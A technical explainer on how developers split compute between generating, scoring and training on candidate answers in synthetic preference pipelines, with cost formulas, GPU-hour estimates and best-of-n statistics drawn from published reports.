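# Splitting compute between generating candidates and training in synthetic preference pipelines

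## What is a synthetic preference pipeline, and which settings decide its compute?

A synthetic preference pipeline improves a language model using judgements from another model instead of from people. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each of many prompts. A second model scores the answers, and training then makes the policy more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers run these pipelines late in training, after supervised fine-tuning on worked examples has taught the model to follow instructions, mostly to make its answers more helpful, better written or safer. Because people don't have to compare answers, computing power rather than labour limits how much preference data a developer can make.

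A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours can use them to generate twenty answers per prompt instead of five, grade the answers with a larger model, or train longer on the answers already generated.

### One round

A round begins with a set of prompts, which many teams take from the supervised stage. For each prompt, the policy generates *n* complete answers, called candidates, which differ because the policy samples words at random. A scorer then rates each candidate. The scorer is either a reward model, which produces a number in a single pass through the network, or a judge, a language model that writes out its grade and so takes more compute. A selection rule picks the candidates for training. Training changes the policy's weights, and a new round can start with fresh candidates from the changed policy.

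The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that builds openly documented models, describes one such round in full. For its 8-billion-parameter model, the team sampled four candidates per prompt. gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, judged the answers, scoring most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best candidate became the "chosen" answer and the worst the "rejected" one. If several tied for worst, the team could take two of them. On the helpfulness prompts, it kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. It also dropped pairs if one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These filters left 154,561 pairs.

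These numbers follow little convention. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four candidates per prompt that the model wrote itself, but built 12,204 pairs, fewer than a twelfth as many.

### One prompt, three ways to train

In this invented example, the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" and *n* is five, a common choice. A reward model returns the scores below, and the last three columns show how three training methods use each candidate.

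| Candidate | Score | DPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot with cold water, then mild detergent; test a hidden corner first | 8.6 | chosen | trained on | +1.25 |
| The same advice without the test | 7.4 | unused | unused | +0.76 |
| Correct, but buried in a history of rugs | 6.1 | unused | unused | +0.22 |
| Scrub with hot water | 3.8 | unused | unused | −0.73 |
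| Pour on chlorine bleach | 1.9 | rejected | unused | −1.51 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pair formed by the blotting answer and the bleach answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss, which training lowers on average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l\right)$$

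Here Δ_w and Δ_l are the shifts in log-probability, relative to a reference model, of the chosen answer (the winner) and the rejected answer (the loser). For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the shift is Δ = log π_θ(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole answer under the policy with its current weights θ. π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets β, a positive number that controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

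Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the blotting answer has risen by 2 and the log-probability of the bleach answer has fallen by 3. With β at 0.1, the bracket is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With β at 0.5, the LLM-jp team's setting, the bracket is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. A larger β therefore brings the loss close to zero with a smaller shift from the reference.

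The loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts, so it can improve even as the blotting answer becomes less likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one further than the chosen one.

The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximise the reward of the policy's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one model's output distribution is from another's. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging log(π_θ/π_ref) over them. It is zero for identical models, and it would be log 2, or 0.69, if every sampled answer were twice as probable under the policy as under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of this objective, in which the best policy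 multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels that term and leaves the bracket in the loss, so DPO can train on a pair without a separate reward model in the training loop. The pipeline still needs a scorer, but only to decide which answer wins.

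Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the bleach answer and trains the policy on the blotting answer alone, as if a person had written it, with the ordinary supervised loss −log π_θ(*y* | *x*). Developers can also select the best candidates across all prompts instead of within each one. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four candidates each, taking the five best candidates overall leaves out one prompt, whose best score is only 0.6, and takes two answers from another. This raises the average score of the training set, but the harder prompts may drop out of it.

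*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a related reinforcement-learning method, for mathematics questions. Reinforcement-learning papers call a candidate a rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each candidate's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the rug example, the average is 5.56 and the standard deviation is 2.43, which gives the weights in the table. Training raises or lowers each candidate's probability in proportion to its weight, with limits on how far one update can go. It uses all five candidates, including the one about the history of rugs. If all five had the same score, every weight would be zero, and the compute used to generate them would produce no training signal.

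The choice among these methods does not depend on the scorer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same reward model to pick the best and worst candidates for DPO and to supply the scores for GRPO.

### Which settings spend the compute

The difference between the methods matters for budgeting as *n* grows. The counts below are for 10,000 prompts, one round and one pass over the data.

| Method | Answers generated and scored, *n* = 5 | Answers in training, *n* = 5 | Answers generated and scored, *n* = 20 | Answers in training, *n* = 20 |
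|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best–worst pairs | 50,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, best per prompt | 50,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Plain GRPO | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

In DPO and rejection sampling, a developer can generate four times as many candidates without changing training, or train for twice as many passes without generating more candidates. In plain GRPO, each added candidate adds compute to both generation and training, and training can take the larger share. In tool-calling tasks, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that the update took most of the running time even at four rollouts per prompt.

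GRPO can also train on fewer candidates than it generates. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generated *n* rollouts on mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers, then trained only on the *m* whose rewards varied most. When *m* = 2, their rule selects the best and worst candidates, as DPO does. In DPO, *n* can still affect the size of the training set if prompts are filtered by a minimum score gap, as the LLM-jp team did. A larger *n* can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, so more prompts pass the filter and the training set grows somewhat.

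Besides *n*, these settings decide the bill:

- **Number of prompts.** More prompts raise the cost of every stage together.
- **Answer length.** Long answers cost more to write, to score and to train on, and they need not be better. The CantoneseLLM team drew half its candidates under an instruction to be extremely detailed. For the 8-billion-parameter model the judge gave these an average of 2.787, against 3.245 for the candidates without the instruction.
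- **Size of the generator and of the scorer.** The generator is usually the policy itself, which fixes its size. The scorer's size is a free choice.
- **Epochs**, meaning passes over the selected data. The LLM-jp team made two. The team behind the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) made one, over more than 100,000 pairs.
- **Number of rounds.** *MINT* (2026), a method for balancing several objectives at once, has both the candidates per turn and the number of rounds as explicit settings in its algorithm, though all its experiments use a single round.

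Rounds also determine how fresh the data is. Data is on-policy if the current policy generated it and stale if an earlier version did. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measures staleness as policy lag, the number of updates between the version that generated an answer and the version that trains on it. A single round of DPO is on-policy only at its first update. The LLM-jp run, with 256 pairs per update and two epochs, made about 1,200 updates, so by the end the model was training on answers roughly 1,200 versions old. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral AI instead sampled two candidates from the current policy for each training example and ranked them with a reward model. It reported clearly better alignment with human preferences than from the offline version.

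The source of the answers can also matter for safety. The Index SLM team first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers to unsafe requests. The model assigned this text low probability, and training on it inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other skills. Using refusals that the model generated itself, under a suitable instruction, avoided both problems. On-policy data is not strictly required, however. Lambert points to two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen answers from a large outside model and the rejected ones from a small one.

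### How to tell whether the compute bought anything

For mathematics and code, the outcome measure is accuracy on held-out problems. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so most work on preference data reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. Judges favor long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by padding.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much answer length affects scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the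 baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the concise and verbose win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

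This is the main measure for DPO experiments. For example, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ways of picking pairs from up to 400 candidates. It corrects only for the judge's length bias, and it measures general helpfulness, so a gain is little evidence of whether a model refuses the right requests. KL divergence is useful alongside it because it measures how far the policy moved to get the gain.

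### The allocation problem

Gholipour and colleagues define the problem for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as finding the strategy that reaches a target quality with the least compute. The total is the compute used in each iteration (generating, scoring, updating the policy and copying the new weights to the machines that generate) summed over the iterations needed. A change that reduces the compute per iteration can also increase the number of iterations needed. Developers of preference pipelines more often start with a budget and have to decide which setting should get the next unit of compute. If another hour of scoring would raise quality more than another hour of sampling, compute should move from sampling to scoring until moving more no longer helps.

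In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), a better scorer helped a small model far more than a second round of training on fresh candidates. The model, a Gemma with 2 billion parameters, started with a length-controlled win rate of 5.88% against GPT-4. DPO on an existing preference dataset raised this to 10.09%. One round on fresh candidates, scored by a separately trained reward model, gave 13.56%, and a second round gave 13.86%. The second round's gain of 0.3 points amounts to two or three instructions out of 805 and could well be chance. When the scorer was instead the reward implicit in the DPO-trained policy, β log(π/π_ref), two rounds reached only 11.13%.

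The benefit of adding compute to one setting depends on the others, so scoring is not always the best use of the next hour of compute. For example, twenty candidates will usually include a better answer than five, but the policy only learns from it if the scorer can pick it out.

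## What do generating, scoring and training each cost?

The extra compute needed for twenty candidates instead of five depends on how much compute one answer takes at each stage. The usual estimate counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

### Counting the operations

A policy with *P* parameters uses about 2*P* floating-point operations (FLOPs) to generate each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Generating an answer of *T* tokens therefore takes about 2*PT* FLOPs.

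Scoring an answer with a reward model of the same size also takes 2*PT* of compute, because the finished answer passes through the network once. Training on an answer takes three times as much. It starts with the same forward pass, then runs a backward pass to find how each parameter should change. In each layer, the backward pass performs two multiplications, each as large as the forward one. One carries the error back to the layer below, and the other computes the correction to the layer's own weights. This adds 4*PT*, for a total of 6*PT*, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives as a common approximation.

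A DPO pair has two answers, so training on it takes 12*PT* FLOPs. The loss also needs the reference model's probability for each answer, which takes two forward passes, or 4*PT*, bringing the total to 16*PT*.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *P* counts only those parameters. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six operations per active parameter for each training token. A very large mixture-of-experts judge can take few FLOPs to run, although the GPUs still have to hold all its weights.

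The rule leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller formula. For a standard design with an internal width of 4,096, attention adds about 4% to the compute at 2,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000. The proportion is similar at every stage, so the ratios between stages change little.

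Leaving out the key-value cache can greatly inflate an estimate of compute. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that online DPO, with eight fresh candidates per prompt in each epoch, takes 688 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning. Its formula runs the whole text through the network again for every new token, so writing 384 tokens after a 128-token prompt counts as 256 forward passes. With a cache, it takes about as much compute as one. Generating eight candidates then takes 16*PT*, scoring them takes another 16*PT*, and training on the resulting pair takes 16*PT*. The total of 48*PT* is eight times the compute of supervised fine-tuning, excluding reward model training.

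That correction makes online DPO look far more attractive. By the corrected count, it uses three times the compute of ordinary DPO, whereas the published overheads imply 344 times. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average rate of unsafe answers was 25.7% after ordinary DPO and 17.1% after online DPO.

### Where the stages cost the same

Generating and scoring one candidate takes 4*PT* of compute, so *n* candidates take 4*nPT*. This equals the 16*PT* of DPO training when *n* is 4. At *n* = 200, generation and scoring take 800*PT*, or 50 times as much as DPO training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on one answer per prompt and takes 6*PT*, which equals the compute for generation and scoring at *n* = 1.5. Picking a best candidate requires at least two, so generating and scoring always take more compute than a single epoch of this training.

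| Training method | Training cost per prompt | Equal-cost *n* | Generation and scoring relative to training, *n* = 20 | The same, *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 16*PT* | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| DPO, two epochs, reference run once | 28*PT* | 7 | 2.9 | 29 |
| SimPO, one epoch | 12*PT* | 3 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one epoch | 6*PT* | 1.5 | 13 | 133 |
| GRPO without a reference model | 6*nPT* | none | 0.67 | 0.67 |

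The second row assumes that the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities before training and stores two numbers per pair, one for each answer. This works because the reference model never changes. It avoids running the reference model again in the second epoch and frees the GPU memory that a second copy of the model would occupy. SimPO, a variant of DPO, doesn't use a reference model. GRPO trains on every candidate, so its ratio doesn't depend on *n*.

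These figures are for a reward model as large as the policy. A reward model ten times larger uses 20*PT* of compute per answer, so writing and scoring a single candidate takes more compute than training on the pair. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem uses almost no compute, which raises the *n* at which generating and scoring take as much compute as DPO training to 8.

### From operations to GPU-hours

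To generate one token, a GPU must read all the model's weights from its memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. If the GPU generates one answer at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

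Batching reduces this waste. A GPU that generates 50 answers at once reads the weights once for every 50 tokens. Memory limits the batch size, because each answer needs its own key-value cache. By Besta and colleagues' formula, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 stores about half a megabyte per token, or 1 gigabyte for a 2,000-token text. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and about 60 of these caches. The GPU must also read the caches for each new token, so even with full memory it reaches only about 4% of its peak arithmetic speed. Many newer models share cache entries between parts of the attention layer, so they can fit several times as many answers.

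Longer answers need larger caches, so fewer of them fit in a batch. Answers also finish at different times. In reinforcement learning on database queries and mathematics problems, *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficient GPU time accounted for 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. Some GPUs were idle while others finished the longest answers in ever smaller batches. The reinforcement learning in *TIDE* has to wait for the last answers before every update, whereas a DPO round waits only once, before training starts.

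Caching the prompt also saves compute. All *n* candidates answer the same prompt, so the GPU can process it once and reuse the result. With a 1,000-token prompt, 500-token answers and *n* = 20, this cuts the tokens processed from 30,000 to 11,000.

Reward models and training steps start from finished answers, so they can process all the tokens in parallel. The GPU then reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and scoring speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. Training also needs much more memory because, besides the weights, training with the usual optimizer stores a high-precision copy of them, plus a gradient and two running averages for each parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 holds. Several GPUs therefore have to divide the stored data among them and communicate at every step.

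Training runs reach very different fractions of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 41% when pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model. The Beam team reached 21% in pretraining, and 7.7% in a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens. The team cut the time per pretraining step by 10% by replacing one normalization routine that had been blocking communication between GPUs. For reinforcement learning on long texts, it saved memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. The same technique in DPO would add a forward pass per answer, raising the compute per pair to 20*PT* and the equal-compute *n* to 5.

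*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another open model, puts utilization in post-training well below 10% and attributes this partly to token-by-token generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends generating on the older A100 instead of the H100, because memory speed limits generation and the two GPUs produce a similar number of tokens per dollar.

The next table applies plausible speeds to a hypothetical DPO round. An 8-billion-parameter policy writes five 500-token candidates for each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model of the same size scores them, and the policy trains for one epoch. Generation runs at 5% of an H100's peak speed, while scoring and training run at 40%. An H100 costs $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use.

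| Stage | FLOPs | Share of FLOPs | GPU-hours | Share of GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 28% | 13.5 | 75% | $27 |
| Scoring | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 28% | 1.7 | 10% | $3 |
| Training | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 44% | 2.7 | 15% | $5 |

Counted in FLOPs, generating and scoring cost 1.25 times as much as training. Counted in GPU-hours, they cost 5.6 times as much. The equal-cost point can be written for any such case. Let *r* be how many times longer an operation takes in generation than in scoring or training, and let *s* be the size of the reward model relative to the policy. Generating and scoring *n* candidates then takes as long as one epoch of DPO when

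$$n = \frac{8}{r + s}$$

If *r* and *s* are both 1, this gives the earlier answer of 4. In the table, *r* is 8, so *n* is 0.9, and 200 candidates would take 225 times as long as training.

Besta and colleagues cite a similar measurement from the developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, who found that generation and scoring took more than 90% of the running time in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tool-calling experiments described earlier, however, spent most of their time on the update. Besta and colleagues also point out that a system can score finished answers while it is still generating others, which reduces the delay.

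### From GPU-hours to money

The round in the table costs about $36. Replacing the reward model with a commercial judge could raise that more than tenfold. The developer usually pays for the tokens a judge reads and the tokens it writes. Suppose the judge grades each of the 300,000 candidates in a separate call, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 per call. At invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the fees come to $450, or 93% of the new total.

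Prompt caching can lower these fees if the provider charges less for text it has already processed. A cache can reuse only an identical beginning, so the grading instructions, which are the same in every call, should come first. The choice between grading candidates one by one and comparing them in pairs matters more as *n* grows. Grading them one by one takes *n* calls per prompt, but comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 10 calls for five candidates and 190 for twenty.

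Repeating judgements multiplies the fees again. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked three commercial models to assess each of 59,960 existing preference pairs under three different prompts, which makes 539,640 calls. It used the results to give each pair its own β, partly to avoid training each model several times with different global values of β. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of four models, by 1.07 and 0.10 points of length-controlled win rate. At the speeds in the table, another DPO run on that many pairs would take about 3 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the judge calls are an expensive way to avoid a few such runs.

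*Writing-RL* (2025) reports what it took to prepare data for reinforcement learning on long-form writing, a task without an answer key. Running the policy took 34.51 GPU-hours and scoring with local models took 41.25, which would cost about $152 in total at $2 an hour. The project also paid $608.71 in fees for outside models to write reference answers, including $375.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a budget in GPU-hours would have left out most of the spending.

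### What developers disclose

Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI break down the time it took to produce Olmo 3 Think, their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from the start of training to the final evaluation, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and its later stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

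In the supervised stage, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of 36,864 GPU-hours. DPO took much less compute. A full sweep of learning rates ran for about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, although an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to failures. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000.

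The breakdown covers training runs and evaluations but has no entry for generating and scoring the preference pairs, so readers choosing *n* can't use it to compare those stages with DPO training.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports generation and training compute separately. Of 16,044 H100-hours, 10,804 went to generation and 4,936 to training, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. But the project generated a synthetic corpus to train models from scratch, so the ratio can't be applied to preference pairs. The total also excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced training data for the auxiliary models.

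Other 2026 reports give totals for whole stages. *EngGPT2* assigns about 4,000 of its roughly 250,000 GPU-hours to all of post-training, or €8,000 at its price of €2 per hour. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning. Beam used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Its pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, about 3.2 million GPU-hours, and its reinforcement learning on agentic tasks used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, roughly 7 million GPU-hours. During that reinforcement learning, about four or five GPUs generated for each one that trained. So post-training can take under 2% of a project's compute or more than half, depending mainly on how much reinforcement learning the developer does.

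Frontier laboratories' published figures are harder to use. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports from Meta's model card that two Llama 4 models took 7.38 million H100-hours, but this covers pretraining only. Besta and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it scaled up reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude while developing its o3 model. The total can't be calculated without the starting amount, and the statement doesn't include the split between generation and training.

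### The cost of finding a recipe

Most of these figures describe the runs that led to a released model. Lambert warns that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion-parameter scale. Many published totals leave this work out. The Indic model's ledger, for example, excludes discarded runs, retries and ablations (trial runs that test one change at a time). *It's All Training* includes development and reports a smaller multiple than Lambert's, with the final corpus taking 6,145 GPU-hours, or 38% of the total.

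Development also changes the balance between stages, because several training runs can share one set of candidates. Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range for a new base model, then repeating the search over a narrower one. If ten DPO runs use the same pairs and stored reference log-probabilities, training takes 124*PT* FLOPs per prompt. The equal-compute *n* rises from 4 to 31 in FLOPs, and from 0.9 to about 7 in GPU-hours at the speeds in the table. A developer planning a long search over training settings can therefore justify generating more candidates than for a single run. On-policy GRPO runs can't share candidates, because each run has to generate them from its own changing policy.

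## How much better is the best of n candidates, and when does it pay to train on it?

Each additional candidate takes as much compute as the one before it but adds less to the best score. The table shows how far the best of *n* lies above the average answer if the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, along with two other measures of the effect of selection.

| *n* | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain per candidate added since the row above | Chance of beating one ordinary answer | KL divergence from the policy, at most |
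|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.09 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.012 | 98% | 3.17 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.003 | 99.5% | 4.30 |

Going from one candidate to two raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 64 to 200 raises it by 0.41. In the rug example, the best of five answers scored 1.25 standard deviations above the average, close to the 1.16 in the table.

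Returns shrink as *n* grows because the upper tail of a normal distribution is thin. The best of *n* answers should lie roughly where only one answer in *n* scores higher. The share of answers more than *z* standard deviations above the mean falls about as fast as e^(−*z*²/2), and setting this equal to 1/*n* gives *z* = √(2 ln *n*). This estimate grows at the right rate but is too high at practical sizes, giving 2.04 instead of 1.42 at *n* = 8 and 3.26 instead of 2.75 at *n* = 200. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) subtracts a correction, which lowers the estimate at *n* = 200 to 2.61.

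Real scores may not be normally distributed. If a judge grading from 1 to 10 gives several candidates a 10, more sampling can't raise the best score. If the policy occasionally writes an answer far better than the rest, more sampling raises the best score by more than the table predicts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) estimates the upper tail of the reward distribution from a limited sample and extrapolates from it. Its search method, which gives more compute to partial answers with promising tails, reached higher rewards than best-of-*n* with the same compute.

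In one preference pipeline, the gains from sampling more candidates followed the normal curve fairly closely. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied their own company's mental health support chatbot. At each turn of 1,500 simulated conversations, they sampled *n* replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A separate model then predicted whether the user would come back. Compared with choosing replies at random, predicted retention rose by 1.00 percentage points at *n* = 2, 1.54 at 4, 2.39 at 8 and 3.74 at 64, or 1.5 to 1.8 points per standard deviation in the table. But Zhu and colleagues warn that their retention model is better at ranking policies than at measuring the differences between them.

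The best of *n* candidates outscores one more answer from the same policy with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), whatever the distribution of scores, because each of the *n* + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper limit, since ties can lower it. The scorer judges these comparisons, so people might prefer the best of eight well under 89% of the time.

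### How far selection moves the output distribution

If no answer comes up twice, choosing the best of *n* multiplies an answer's probability by *nF*^(*n*−1), where *F* is the share of the policy's answers that score lower. With *n* = 8, the best answer becomes eight times as likely, while the median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, or ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *F*. For the best of *n*, *F* behaves like the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/*n*. This gives

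$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. The formula grows without limit as *n* increases, but the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most double the better answer's probability.

The formula is accurate if *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, because any exact wording of several hundred tokens is very improbable. The condition may fail if the policy repeats a stock refusal word for word.

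The bound grows with ln *n*, while the expected best score grows roughly with the square root of ln *n*. From *n* = 8 to *n* = 64, the bound rises 2.6-fold but the score rises only 1.6-fold, so each further gain in score takes a larger shift in the distribution.

### Tasks with a right answer

When a program can check an answer, the score is usually pass or fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

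$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At *p* = 0.1, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 57% for eight attempts and 99.9% for 64. The same formula applies to preference data when a pipeline sets a minimum score, as the LLM-jp team did. If one candidate in ten clears the minimum, 34% of prompts will have at least one that does with four candidates, and 57% will with eight.

These figures assume that all prompts are equally hard. If *p* is instead 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.01 for the rest, one attempt solves 25.5% of prompts, eight solve 54%, 64 solve 74% and 200 solve 93%. If every prompt had *p* = 0.255, eight attempts would solve 91%. In the mixed set, eight attempts solve almost all the easy prompts, so nearly all later gains come from the hard ones.

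Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed problems whose difficulty varies continuously. On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with *n*, which they confirmed on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. But the failure rate averaged over problems falls only as *n*^(−*b*) if, for *p* close to zero, the number of problems with success probability near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law.

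The exponent *b* determines how many more attempts it takes to lower the failure rate. Halving it takes twice as many attempts when *b* = 1 and ten times as many when *b* = 0.3. Developers can estimate *b* from how single-attempt success rates vary between problems. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling compute than fitting a curve to the results at many values of *n*.

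### Sampling more at serving time

A developer can use best-of-*n* without any training by generating and scoring *n* answers to every user query. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat models often use related techniques. Most research on this approach, known as test-time scaling, uses tasks whose answers can be checked.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Five attempts per issue with this model solved 29.6% for $10.80, while a single attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

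The software came with tests that could identify a correct fix. Without such a check, extra attempts helped far less. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they used majority voting or reward models to choose one answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Preference pipelines rarely have anything like a software test, so the success formula can badly overstate the benefit of more candidates.

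Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether sampling could replace a larger model. They also used MATH, and divided samples between new answers and revisions of earlier ones according to each question's difficulty. With 64 samples, this matched ordinary best-of-*n* with 256. The comparison excludes the compute for estimating difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

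They then compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, giving both the same total compute for pretraining and serving. The smaller model needs less compute for pretraining, so it can use the rest to generate more samples. By their formula, it can use 14 + 39/*R* times its normal serving compute, where *R* is the number of tokens generated in service divided by the number of pretraining tokens. This is about 258 times at *R* = 0.16 but only 16 times at *R* = 22, because under heavy use the saved compute is spread over many more queries. Sampling more from the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the larger model did better on the hardest questions or under heavy use.

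Developers who know in advance that they will sample repeatedly may want a different model from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training length and number of samples together under a single compute budget. It consistently finds that small models trained on far more data than usual work best, because small models use less compute per sample.

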